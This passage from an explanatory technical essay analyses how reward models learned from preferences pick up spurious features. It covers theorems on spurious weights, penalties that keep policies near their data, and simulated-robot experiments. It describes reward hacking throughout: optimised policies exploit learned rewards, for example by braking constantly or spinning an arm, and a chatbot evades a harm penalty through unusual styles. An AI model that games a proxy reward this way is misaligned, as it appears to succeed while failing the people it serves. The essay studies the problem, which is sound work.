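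This head start can last because each comparison changes the model in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. That probability starts at 0.5. If the light alone lets the model predict a choice with 97 per cent confidence, it falls to 0.03, and that comparison has about a seventeenth of its original influence. Training then does little more to teach the model what a pedestrian looks like. Researchers call this gradient starvation. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) reviews it as one of several accounts of shortcut learning.

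Reward models for language models start with many features already learned. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* explains that engineers usually take a trained language model and add a small output layer, often a single linear one, that turns its internal representation into a score. If that representation already encodes length or a flattering tone, the new layer can use it immediately. Correctness may be much harder to extract. More data can help if they include enough cases where relying on the easy feature gives the wrong result.

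### The balance point of a preference fit

Moya and colleagues calculate how much weight training on preference data puts on a spurious feature. They mainly analyse Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In their simplified setting, scores are weighted sums of fixed features, so DPO amounts to logistic regression on feature differences. Fitting a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry model is a special case, so the results also apply to reward models.

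Each comparison has one causal and one spurious feature, and Δc and Δs are their values for the preferred option minus their values for the rejected one. Over the training distribution, the averages of these differences are m_c and m_s, the averages of their squares are s_cc and s_ss, and the average of their product is s_cs. The vector μ has entries m_c and m_s, and the matrix Σ has s_cc and s_ss on its diagonal and s_cs in both off-diagonal entries.

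Training moves the weights θ towards the features of preferred options. If the model's score differences, or margins, are small, each comparison pushes with a strength of about 1/2 minus a quarter of its margin. The pushes balance when

Σθ = 2μ.

DPO has a setting β for how strongly training holds the new model to the old one, and in general the right-hand side is (2/β)μ. DPO also measures θ from the original model's weights. For a reward model, β is 1 and the starting point is zero. Solving the two equations for the spurious weight gives

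θ_s = 2·(s_cc·m_s − s_cs·m_c) / (s_cc·s_ss − s_cs²).

The first term in the numerator is mean spurious bias, meaning that preferred options have more of the spurious feature on average. The second is correlation leakage, which occurs when the spurious feature varies with the causal one. The paper's Theorem 4.1 states that if Σ is invertible, so that no feature is redundant, and either m_s or s_cs is nonzero, then θ_s is "generically" nonzero. The paper then bounds the harm this weight does once the correlation changes.

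The two terms have opposite signs when the averages and the correlation are positive. The following values use s_cc = s_ss = 1, s_cs = 0.5 and m_c = 0.1:

| m_s | Causal weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.05 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.267 | −0.133 |

In the last row, preferred clips have a lit indicator no more often than rejected ones, and the fitted reward penalises the light. Leakage on its own therefore puts a negative weight on a positively correlated feature. The weight becomes positive only when the mean bias is large enough to outweigh the leakage, and in the middle row the two effects cancel exactly.

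### When the two channels cancel

The middle row is what an unbiased labeller would produce. Suppose people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with a weight of 0.2 on the causal feature and none on the light. For a pair of clips whose causal features differ by d, the chance of choosing the first minus the chance of choosing the second is about 0.2·d/2. Averaging over pairs gives m_c ≈ 0.2·s_cc/2 = 0.1 and m_s ≈ 0.2·s_cs/2 = 0.05. Preferred clips have the light on more often only because the light is correlated with the causal feature. The two products in the formula for θ_s are then equal, so the spurious weight is zero.

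The light also gets zero weight without small margins if the data is unlimited. Logistic regression then has its lowest loss when it predicts the true probability of every choice, as it does with a causal weight of 0.2 and a spurious weight of 0. If neither feature is redundant, no other pair of weights makes the same predictions, so the light gets zero weight even if its correlation with the hazard is 0.99.

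This requires labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with a true reward that is a weighted sum of causal features only. The reward model must also receive all those features without noise, and the fit must use no penalty and run to completion. Each cause of spurious weight described earlier violates one of these conditions or leaves too little data to separate the features.

In the proof, Moya and colleagues define "generically" as outside a set of problems of measure zero. If somebody picked the averages and correlations at random, the probability of exact cancellation would be zero. But when the labeller is unbiased, the labelling itself ties m_s to s_cs, so the data always fall in the exceptional set. The theorem therefore shows only that a correlated feature gains weight unless the way the data arose keeps the two channels in balance.

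The informal summary in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) omits this qualification. It assumes a linear utility function, imperfect correlations, unlimited data, labels that never favour the worse option and weights that change little during training, and concludes that the trained system will put nonzero weight on spurious features. That is too strong in general. If the feature differences between randomly ordered options are normally distributed around zero and true value is a weighted sum of the causal ones, the balance equation gives zero spurious weight even with error-free labels. Error-free labels are also hard to reconcile with the assumption of small margins. With a single normally distributed causal feature, the balance equation would give an average margin of about 1.27, but the approximation needs margins well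 below 1.

### What prevents the cancellation in the experiments

Moya and colleagues note that their theory depends only on the statistics of feature differences, so it does not need a Bradley–Terry labeller, and several of their datasets do not use one. In one test of the linear theory, they drew the differences directly from a normal distribution with a nonzero mean and an arbitrary covariance. In another, they set the covariance between matching causal and spurious features to 0.5 and chose small nonzero means separately. Because no simulated labeller produced these data, the means did not have to be in the proportion that cancellation requires.

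In a third dataset, the features were independent of each other, but the simulated labeller gave weight to both spurious and non-spurious features. The paper's general description of its linear data also makes the labels depend on the difference in all features. A reward model that puts weight on the spurious features then correctly reproduces the labeller's taste, which is like that of people who prefer a glowing indicator. That taste conflicts with the paper's assumption that changing a spurious feature leaves preferences unchanged.

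One dataset comes close to the ideal case. Its features were normally distributed and correlated, and the Bradley–Terry labeller used only the causal ones. Moya and colleagues trained on 10,000 comparisons for 15,000 steps, with 30 random seeds. The spurious weights overshot the theoretical prediction, then drifted down but were still above it when training ended. The researchers attribute the gap to margins that had grown too large for the approximation to be accurate. Stopping training too early could also produce this pattern, and a finite sample would leave some spurious weight even if unlimited data would leave none.

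The approximate equations show why such weight takes so long to disappear. Suppose the hazard and the light each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and their true weights are 1 and 0. After the first small step, the light has nine tenths as much weight as the hazard, because preferred clips contain nearly as much of one as of the other. The light's weight peaks at about 0.40, when the hazard's is 0.55. It then falls, but reaching 0.05 takes about fourteen times as long as reaching the peak. Only disagreements between the features can move weight from the light to the hazard, and these are small when the correlation is 0.9, so stopping training early leaves some weight on the light.

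The neural-network experiment resembles the noisy camera case. A hidden quality score determined the preferences. The network received a scrambled mixture of features, including ten causal ones that each measured quality with noise of scale 1.0. Averaging all ten would still leave noise of about 0.32. The mixture also contained a spurious shortcut that tracked quality with noise of only 0.15. The trained network was about 70 percentage points more accurate when the spurious features agreed with quality than when they conflicted with it. The best prediction from these inputs relies strongly on the shortcut, so the experiment does not show that a network would rely on a spurious feature if it had clear measurements of the causes.

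In the language-model experiment, a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, chose between two hotels. The text included all the attributes that determined which was better: price, distance, star rating and amenities whose value varied with the guest's needs. The building's age, lobby size and number of staff had no effect on quality, but the experimenters set them according to it, with a correlation strength of 0.99. Any one of these numbers therefore summarised what the model would otherwise have had to work out from several attributes. The model made one pass through 5,000 comparisons, which gave it little opportunity to separate the spurious features from the ones that determined quality. Several causes of spurious weight were present at once, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

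Another of the paper's illustrations falls outside the theorem because one feature is redundant. Its data are repeated comparisons within the same three pairs of items, and in each pair the spurious feature differs exactly when one of the causal features does. The true weights are 0.1 for that causal feature and 0 for the spurious one, but the comparisons determine only their sum. Gradient training that starts both weights at zero changes them by the same amount at every step. With enough comparisons, both end near 0.05, and further comparisons of the same pairs leave them there.

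## How the correlation breaks when the reward is used

The light can stop being correlated with the hazard because the world changes, for example when engineers move the reward model to another car, or because a policy trained on the reward behaves in ways that no driver did.

### When the world changes

In the noisy-camera example of the previous section, the fitted estimate of the hazard was one twelfth of the camera reading plus ten twelfths of the light reading, and its expected squared error was 1/12. Suppose engineers install this reward model in a car where the lamp in that position has nothing to do with braking, though its readings vary as much as before, with a variance of 1.1. The estimate now picks up only a twelfth of the hazard, through the camera, and misses the other eleven twelfths. It also picks up a twelfth of the camera's noise and ten twelfths of an irrelevant lamp. The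 squared error is

(11/12)² + (1/12)² + (10/12)² × 1.1 = 232/144 ≈ 1.61.

A model fitted without the light would still have an error of 0.5, and always guessing the average hazard would give an error of 1.0. In the new car, using the light makes the reward model less accurate than always guessing the average.

A policy depends more on how the reward ranks the options than on the reward's exact size. For normally distributed readings, the estimate ranks two random moments correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the estimate's correlation with the true hazard.

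| State of the light | Squared error | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.08 | 91% |
| Stuck at its average reading | 0.85 | 75% |
| Unrelated to the hazard | 1.61 | 53% |
| Reversed | 3.14 | 11% |
| Model fitted without the light | 0.50 | 75% |

A stuck light does less damage than its squared error suggests. The estimate is then a twelfth of the camera reading plus a constant, so it ranks moments in the same order as the model without the light, which uses half the camera reading. But a hazard adds only a sixth as much to the reward for braking as it would in that model, so a competing reward for making progress could outweigh it. A light that varies for unrelated reasons destroys most of the ordering, and a light that goes out when the driver brakes reverses most of it.

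### What more data can repair

Moya and colleagues analyse this kind of shift for models fitted to comparisons. They score a model by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the preferred option, so higher is better. As before, θ_s is the weight on the spurious feature and m_s is the average amount by which preferred options exceed rejected ones in that feature. Their Proposition 5.2 assumes small margins and causal features whose average differences stay the same. Moving from training to deployment then changes the score by about

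(β/2) · θ_s · (m_s in deployment − m_s in training),

with β equal to 1 for a reward model. The weight does harm only if the change in m_s has the opposite sign. If preferred clips come to have a lit indicator more often than in training, a positive weight on the light improves the score.

One case in the previous section had weights of 0.133 on both features and average differences of 0.1 in both. If m_s falls to −0.1 in deployment, the formula predicts a loss of 0.0133. This figure is rough, because the light's correlation with the causal feature would probably reverse too, say from 0.5 to −0.5. Including the next term of the expansion then reduces the loss to 0.0089, which still leaves the score slightly below that of a model with no weights.

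Theorem 5.3 in the same paper separates the harm that more data can repair from the harm that it cannot. Let J be the score in deployment, θ_Q the weights that would maximise it, θ_P the weights that unlimited training data would give, and θ̂ the weights fitted to n comparisons. The shortfall of the fitted model is

J(θ_Q) − J(θ̂) = [J(θ_Q) − J(θ_P)] + [J(θ_P) − J(θ̂)].

The first bracket is the shift term, and it does not involve n. The second is the estimation term. The theorem bounds the estimation term, with probability at least 1 − δ, by a factor κ times

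Γ = 2β√(2(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + B√λ,

where d is the number of features, B limits the size of the weights and λ is the strength of the ridge penalty. The factor κ reflects how fast the deployment score changes around θ_P. The proof needs bounded features and weights, small margins, and a deployment distribution whose loss is not much more sharply curved than the training loss. With two features, a negligible penalty and δ at 5 per cent, Γ is 0.2 for 1,000 comparisons and 0.02 for 100,000.

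The noisy camera also has a shift term, measured in squared error. The best fit for the new car is half the camera reading, which has an error of 0.5. The shift term is therefore 1.61 − 0.5 = 1.11, no matter how many recordings the engineers collect from the old car. Moya and colleagues call this part irreducible, but that is true only for data from the same source, and recordings from the new car would remove it.

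The shift term can also be zero. This happens under the conditions in the previous section that leave the light with no weight. The best weights then stay the same however the correlation changes, and only the estimation term is left.

In Moya and colleagues' neural-network experiment, the shortcut measured quality more precisely than the causal features did. With the correlation reversed, the network's accuracy stayed near 25 per cent even as the training data grew. In the hotel experiment, the language model chose correctly in 92 per cent of cases like those in training. Its accuracy fell to 74 per cent when the experimenters suppressed the correlation between the irrelevant attributes and quality, and to 64 per cent when they reversed it.

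### When the policy changes the data

A policy can break the correlation without any change to the car or the road. Suppose time runs in steps and the light shows whether the car was braking at the previous step. Hazards last ten steps and fill a tenth of the time. The true reward is 1 for braking during a hazard, −1 for braking without one and 0 for not braking. The learned reward is 1 for braking while the light is on and 0 otherwise. A perfect driver produces the following data:

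| Situation and action | Steps in 100 | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard begins, light off, driver brakes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hazard continues, light on, driver brakes | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Hazard has just ended, light on, driver releases the pedal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear road, light off, driver carries on | 89 | 0 | 0 |

The two rewards agree on 99 steps out of 100, and their correlation is 0.94. But the table has no row for braking on a clear road with the light on, so nothing in the data contradicts the learned reward in that case.

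When a policy is trained to maximise the learned reward with a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. If the light is off, braking earns nothing immediately but turns the light on, and every later step of braking earns 1. The discounted total is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. Waiting one step before braking reduces this to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the optimal policy brakes immediately and never stops. Its true reward averages 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8 per step, compared with 0.1 for the driver.

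Unlike this policy, the imitator in de Haan and colleagues' example never starts braking when the indicator light is off. An optimiser with a discount factor of zero has no reason to start either, because both actions earn zero reward while the light is off. With any positive discount factor γ, starting now is worth γ more than starting one step later, so the optimal policy takes an unrewarded first step of braking to turn the light on. A policy that begins by acting at random would find the reward as soon as it braked twice in a row.

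Under constant braking, the learned reward is 1 at every step, hazard or not, so it carries no information about the true reward. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), bases its definition of reward hacking on this kind of breakdown. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions of some base policy, here the driver. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition covers both hand-written and learned rewards. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed correlates with short journeys when people drive normally. A policy trained to maximise average speed used its cars to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind the block could not get on. Tien and colleagues measured the corresponding shift for learned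 rewards in simulated robots.

### When the policy chooses among rare answers

A language model that gives a single answer has no later steps to exploit, but it can still leave the training distribution by choosing answers that used to be rare. Engineers usually train it on a learned reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model. This penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(b·r), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here r is the answer's learned reward and b is the optimisation pressure, which is higher when the penalty is weaker.

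*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case in which the true and learned rewards both give good answers 0, but the learned reward overrates bad answers, whose true reward is −1. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad and the learned reward gives bad answers +1. The mean squared error on the original model's answers is then only 0.004, but training on the learned reward raises the share of bad answers from 0.1 per cent to 13 per cent at b = 5 and to 96 per cent at b = 10.

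Their first theorem bounds the resulting loss, compared with training on the true reward, by

(b/2) × coverage factor × variance of the reward error.

The variance is computed over the data used to check the reward. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of an answer's probability after optimisation to its probability in those data, across policies optimised for the learned reward, the true reward and every mixture of the two. At b = 10, optimisation makes each bad answer about 957 times as likely, so the bound is 5 × 957 × 0.004, or about 19. The actual loss, including the KL penalty, is 1.6. The bound is loose, but it shows how a tiny average error can become a large loss once a policy concentrates on the cases where the learned reward is wrong.

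Labelling more answers from the original model is an inefficient way to fix this. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that an expert's label corrects the reward only for the exact answer it concerns. If there are 100 different bad answers, their results imply that after 71,000 labels on the original model's answers, the model optimised at b = 10 would, with 95 per cent probability, still give a bad answer at least 72 per cent of the time. About 1,500 labels are enough if the labelled answers come from a distribution designed to cover the models that optimisation might produce. This difference would be smaller for a real reward model, which can generalise from one labelled answer to similar ones.

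### Low training error does not guarantee low regret

In a 2025 conference paper, Lukas Fluri and colleagues ask how accurate a reward model would have to be before it was safe to optimise. They measure a policy's failure by its regret, which is the gap between the best achievable true reward and the policy's own, divided by the gap between the best and worst achievable true rewards. Regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. They use the term "error-regret mismatch" for what Tien and colleagues call reward misidentification.

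The braking example is an extreme case. The learned reward is off by 1 at one step in 100, and the true reward has a range of 2, so the average error is 0.5 per cent of the range. The best policy earns 0.1 per step, and the worst, which brakes only when the road is clear, earns −0.9. Constant braking earns −0.8, so its regret is 0.9.

Fluri and colleagues call a training distribution safe, for a chosen error limit ε and regret limit L, if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. They prove a reassuring result first. If every combination of state and action has some probability in the training data, there is an ε small enough to make the distribution safe. A sufficient condition is

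ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of policies' total rewards / range of the reward) × (lowest probability of any combination) × L.

The braking example has eight combinations of hazard, light and action. If the rarest makes up 0.1 per cent of the data and the engineers accept a regret of up to 0.5, the average error must be below about 0.018 per cent of the reward's range. The brake-indicator reward's error is almost thirty times this limit. Camera images allow so many combinations that the rarest has a tiny probability, and the permitted error shrinks with it. Fluri and colleagues show that the bound is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof could not relax it much.

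If ε stays fixed instead, a distribution is unsafe whenever some policy has regret of at least L and the state-action pairs it visits make up less than ε of the training data. A reward model can then give that policy a huge reward with almost no increase in training error. Recordings of the perfect driver meet this condition for any ε, because the worst policy brakes on clear roads and fails to brake in hazards, and the driver never did either. A reward model could match the true reward on every recorded step and still rank the worst policy first.

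Fluri and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that receives dangerous requests. Its reward model penalises harmful answers, but these can come in countless styles, and the training data will contain hardly any with a cat emoji in place of every space. With enough such styles, no choice of training data is safe. If 100 bad policies have no answers in common, for example, the answers of at least one must make up 1 per cent of the training data or less.

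These are worst-case results, in which a single misleading reward model makes a distribution unsafe even if no training procedure would ever produce that model. Fluri and colleagues leave open how much of the failure seen in practice arises this way. The gap between the worst case and practice is smaller for the brake light than for an arbitrary error about emoji, because there are specific reasons why fitting a reward model would favour the light.

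### Keeping the policy near the data

The usual protection is to penalise a policy for moving away from a reference policy, such as the original language model. Fluri and colleagues prove that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference if the training data cover every combination of state and action, the reference policy is not already optimal for the penalised true reward, and the reward model is accurate enough. But they also prove that, for any fixed penalty strength, the training distribution is unsafe if a worst-case policy visits states and actions that are rare enough in the data. A version of this result applies to language models trained on comparisons with a KL penalty when, for every prompt, some bad answer is sufficiently unlikely under the original model. The KL penalty for choosing an answer grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, so a moderately large error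 in the reward can outweigh it, and an error on a very rare answer barely affects the training loss.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a stricter penalty, based on how often the policy reaches each combination of state and action. Write p for these frequencies under the new policy and q for the base policy's. The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ p²/q − 1,

which grows rapidly when the policy spends time where the base policy rarely went. Their Theorem 5.1 gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. If ρ is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and each improvement is in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy, then

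true improvement ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)].

The theorem requires the new policy to do only things the base policy sometimes did. Constant braking violates this when the base policy is the perfect driver. Suppose instead that the driver holds the brake one step too long after one hazard in ten. Braking on a clear road with the light on then makes up 0.1 per cent of the data, compared with 90 per cent under constant braking, and χ² is about 809. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend maximising the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². With the multiple they derive, constant braking scores 1 − 3.2 = −2.2, whereas driving like the human scores 0.09. The penalty discourages constant braking, but the reward model still relies on the light.

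A penalty only on differences in actions can miss such a shift, because small differences add up over many steps. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, the proxy overweighted the cost of insulin. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step drove patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. With the best-tuned KL penalty on actions, the true reward was −73,400, no better than the base policy's −72,600. The chi-squared penalty on states and actions raised it to −47,600, close to the −43,400 of a policy trained on the true reward.

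*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains a policy against the worst true reward that fits the known correlation. For constant braking and the slightly imperfect driver, that worst case is about 8 standard deviations below the driver's average reward, while the actual drop in the example is 3. In states the reference policy never visits, the true reward could be arbitrarily low, even if the correlation on the driver's own recordings is 0.94 or 0.99.

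### When weight on the light does no harm

A reward model can keep some weight on a spurious feature without causing problems. Moya and colleagues call such a weight "benign" when the feature's average differences stay the same in deployment. In the noisy-camera example, the weight is useful as long as the whole relationship between light and hazard stays the same. The policy must also be unable to produce the feature for its own benefit. The brake lights of the car in front are safer evidence of a hazard than the brake indicator in the policy's own car, because the policy cannot switch them on by pressing its brake pedal.

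The weight may also be too small to change what the policy does. Suppose the learned reward in the braking problem is the true reward plus a bonus w for braking while the light is on, and that hazards arrive without warning, with a chance of 1 in 90 at each clear step. On a clear road with the light on, one more step of braking costs 1 and earns w. It also keeps the light on for a hazard that may begin at the next step, where the lit indicator would earn another w. Further braking pays when

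w + 0.9 × w/90 > 1,

which means a bonus above 0.99. With a smaller bonus, the optimal policy drives exactly like the human. Between 0.99 and about 1.11, the car drives normally until its first hazard and then never releases the brake, and above 1.11 it brakes from the start. The harm therefore appears suddenly rather than growing with the weight. The threshold also falls with the true cost of needless braking. If that cost were 0.1 instead of 1, a bonus of 0.1 would be enough to keep the car braking.

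A reward can depend heavily on the light and still leave the best policy unchanged. Michaud and colleagues point to potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. Braking adds 0.9 to the reward because the light will be on at the next step. At that step, the lit light subtracts 1, which is worth 0.9 now after discounting. The two cancel, so the policy gains nothing by turning on the light.

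Spurious features that have little influence on the margin between two options in training can still matter in deployment. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) measures reliance on these features by their average squared contribution to that margin over the training distribution. A feature that never differs between the options in training adds nothing to this measure, even if its weight is large, but it can affect the margin when it differs in deployment.

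Sometimes a wrong reward works in a new environment by luck. In one of Michaud and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent earned a reward by moving onto a goal block, which hid the block from view. The learned reward was high when no goal block was visible and low otherwise. The researchers then added a second block, so that one was always in view. The learned reward's values changed greatly, but a policy trained on it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues note that if the environment had an object that removed all the goal blocks, an agent trained on this reward would head for that object and never reach a goal.

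## Simulated robots: accurate reward models, poor behaviour

So far, the numbers for rewards that fail under optimisation have mostly come from worked examples. Tien and colleagues were the first to study the problem systematically in rewards that neural networks had learned from comparisons. They used simulated robots with a known true reward, so they could measure each policy by both the true reward and the learned one.

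### Three tasks with a known true reward

In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its fingertip to a target. The true reward at each step is minus the distance to the target, minus a penalty for large motor commands. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a patient's arm. The true rewards for these two tasks also depend on factors such as spilled food and the force on the patient.

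Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward, then recorded it while replacing a share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. They paired each of the 324 resulting trajectories with every other, giving 52,326 comparisons, and a program always labelled the trajectory with the higher true reward as preferred. A network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units learned a reward from these comparisons. The researchers tested it on 1,770 comparisons among 60 other trajectories. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each.

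The results are averages over three runs. The first number in each pair is for the policy trained on the learned reward, and the second is for the policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success rate | Total learned reward | Total true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 / 0.827 | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 / 0.990 | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 |
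| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 / 0.970 | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy the higher total, so policy training had worked and the reward was wrong.

A simulated runner called HalfCheetah provides a contrast. With 52,326 comparisons, the learned reward gave the good policy a score of 816 and the policy trained on that reward only 191. The trained policy's low success rate, 0.330 against 0.860 for the good policy, was therefore mainly a failure of policy training. With only 780 comparisons, the learned reward scored the worse policy higher. Tien and colleagues attribute the improvement with more comparisons to HalfCheetah's simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on one input, forward speed.

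More data helped less in the main tasks. The success rate in Feeding rose from 0.057 with 780 comparisons to 0.437 with 7,140 and 0.603 with 52,326, but in Itch Scratching it never exceeded 0.013. In Reacher, increasing the number of comparisons from 7,140 to 52,326 raised the reward model's test accuracy from 0.962 to 0.966, while the policy's true reward fell from −11.9 to −42.7.

The networks had less information to learn from than the number of comparisons suggests. With error-free labels, 52,326 comparisons contain no more information than a ranking of the 324 trajectories from best to worst. Many of the pairs also compare skilled behaviour with nearly random behaviour, and a reward model can rank those pairs correctly using almost any feature that changes with skill.

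### How each policy went wrong

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. The reward model correctly gave a lower score to an arm that only folded up than to one that reached the target. But it also gave a slight positive weight to the arm's angular velocity, because fast-moving states in the recordings had slightly higher true rewards. If each unit of speed added 0.01 to the reward, a speed of 5 would add 0.05, which would hardly affect any comparison, but a speed of 500 would add 5 at every step. The policy could reach speeds that never occurred in the recordings, so it received more reward from the model by spinning than by reaching the target.

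In the Feeding task, the learned reward used a signed distance instead of an absolute one. Let d be the distance in centimetres from the mouth to the spoon, positive when the spoon is in front of the mouth and negative when it is behind. The true reward falls as |d| grows, so it is highest at the mouth. In nearly all the recordings the spoon approached from the front, where −d and −|d| are equal. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, −|d| is −10 but −d is +10, so the policy moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

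In Itch Scratching, the learned reward rose with the commands to the last two joints of the robot's arm. The policy turned the end of the arm in circles while trying to keep the tool near the itch. This was flailing, although the reward model had correctly given a different kind of flailing a lower score than real scratching. The reward also included a signed distance, as in Feeding.

Only the Reacher failure closely resembles the brake indicator. Angular velocity is not part of Reacher's true reward, just as the light is not a reason for braking. In the other two tasks, the networks misused causal features. The distance to the mouth is one such feature, and so are the joint commands in Itch Scratching, because the true reward penalises large commands in any direction. Removing irrelevant inputs from the data could not have prevented these two failures.

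### Changing the inputs, the network and the labels

Eight of Reacher's 13 inputs are distractors, such as the joint angles and the target's coordinates. When Tien and colleagues removed all eight, the policy improved greatly, but the reward model's test accuracy rose only slightly. The more distractors remained, the worse the policy did. In Feeding, removing the distractors brought no benefit, as one would expect if the misused input was a causal one. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, later built a simulated task with a deliberate distractor, an object's colour, whose correlation with the object's size was reversed between training and test.

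Larger networks did not reliably improve performance. In Reacher with the full dataset, performance rose at first as the networks grew, then dropped below that of the smallest network. With only 780 comparisons, larger networks led to worse policies. Performance improved steadily with network size only in Feeding with the full dataset.

Errors in the labels made the policies much worse, but the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. One simulated labeller chose according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities and so occasionally preferred the worse trajectory. Others gave less weight to early steps, skipped pairs in which both trajectories were bad, or gave the wrong answer one time in ten. With the Bradley–Terry labeller and the one that skipped pairs, test accuracy was at least as high as with error-free labels. Some reward models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 led to worse policies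 than models trained on less data with an accuracy of 0.985.

The Bradley–Terry labeller was wrong in under 3 per cent of comparisons, yet adding more of its comparisons seemed to make the results worse. In the ideal case described earlier, a reward model trained on such a labeller's comparisons puts no weight on a spurious feature, but that case requires unlimited data and a fit that runs to completion without a penalty. Here the data came from a few hundred trajectories, and training penalised large weights and stopped once the validation loss had failed to improve for ten epochs.

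Hiding a cause of the reward had the largest effect. Tien and colleagues removed the information about the food from the Feeding task. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99 per cent of the time, so the policy did not need this information, but the reward model did. Policies trained on the learned reward succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time when the reward model could observe the food and 4.0 per cent when it could not. In the latter case, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The reward model had put too much weight on the distance it could observe, and some on a joint angle unrelated to the goal.

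The 0.973 here is much higher than the 0.603 in the main experiment, although the reward model could observe every relevant input in both. Tien and colleagues give the same estimate of distribution shift, 4.732, for this model and for one with three hidden layers of 256 units, so the larger network probably explains the difference. Network size may therefore explain much of the original failure on Feeding.

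Itch Scratching still failed with more data, larger networks, perfect labels, no distractors and full information. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved a minimum distance since its last contact and does not press too hard. The reward model's inputs included all the measurements needed to determine this, but performance improved drastically only when the researchers added an input called "scratched", which directly indicated whether a scratch had occurred. They suspect that the network learned simple correlations that held throughout a trajectory instead of a rule in which each input matters only in combination with others.

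### How far the policies drifted

To measure distribution shift, Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the states and actions in the reward model's training data from those the policy produced. They used its outputs to estimate the KL divergence in each direction, then added the two estimates. The table gives this sum before and after several changes to the reward model's inputs or labels.

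| Task | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | Hide the food | 4.7 | 45.7 |
| Feeding | Use Bradley–Terry labels instead of error-free ones | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| Itch Scratching | Remove the "scratched" input | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Reacher, 7,140 comparisons | Use Bradley–Terry labels | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| Reacher, 52,326 comparisons | Use Bradley–Terry labels | 7.4 | 6.7 |

Worse rewards generally produced policies that were further from the training data, but the last row is an exception. Such drift is also not necessarily harmful. Removing the distractors from Feeding increased the divergence from 4.7 to 7.0.

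A second measure, EPIC, compares the learned reward with the true one directly. Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced it in 2020. It first removes differences that cannot affect the best policy, such as scale and potential shaping, and then calculates

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards over a chosen set of situations. Identical rewards have a distance of 0 and unrelated ones a distance of about 0.707.

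Which of two reward models is closer to the true reward can depend on the situations used to compare them. On the training distribution, a reward model with three layers of 256 units was closer than the standard small network, with a distance of 0.210 compared with 0.233. On the situations that arose during policy training, the larger model was farther away, with a distance of 0.707 compared with 0.598. Its correlation with the true reward thus fell from about 0.91 to about zero.

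Label errors in Feeding produced the same reversal on a smaller scale. The reward fitted to Bradley–Terry labels was closer to the true reward on the training distribution (0.136 against 0.165) but further from it during policy training (0.164 against 0.130). All four distances correspond to correlations of about 0.95, so EPIC would have been little help in predicting how badly the policy did. When the food was hidden, the distance was already 0.684 on the training distribution. Engineers could not use EPIC this way outside a simulation, because they would need to know the true reward.

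Tien and colleagues tried to penalise drift by subtracting a multiple of the classifier's divergence estimate from the learned reward, with multiples from 0.01 to 10. This made performance even worse. They had trained the classifier in advance and did not update it, and they believe it gave the policy one more thing to exploit. The penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues used did improve the true reward in a diabetes simulator, so the fixed classifier may be the problem.

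In a preliminary experiment, the researchers also tried adding new comparisons during training. In each round, they compared ten trajectories from the latest policy with one another and with older ones, then updated both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

### Rewards that fail to train a second policy

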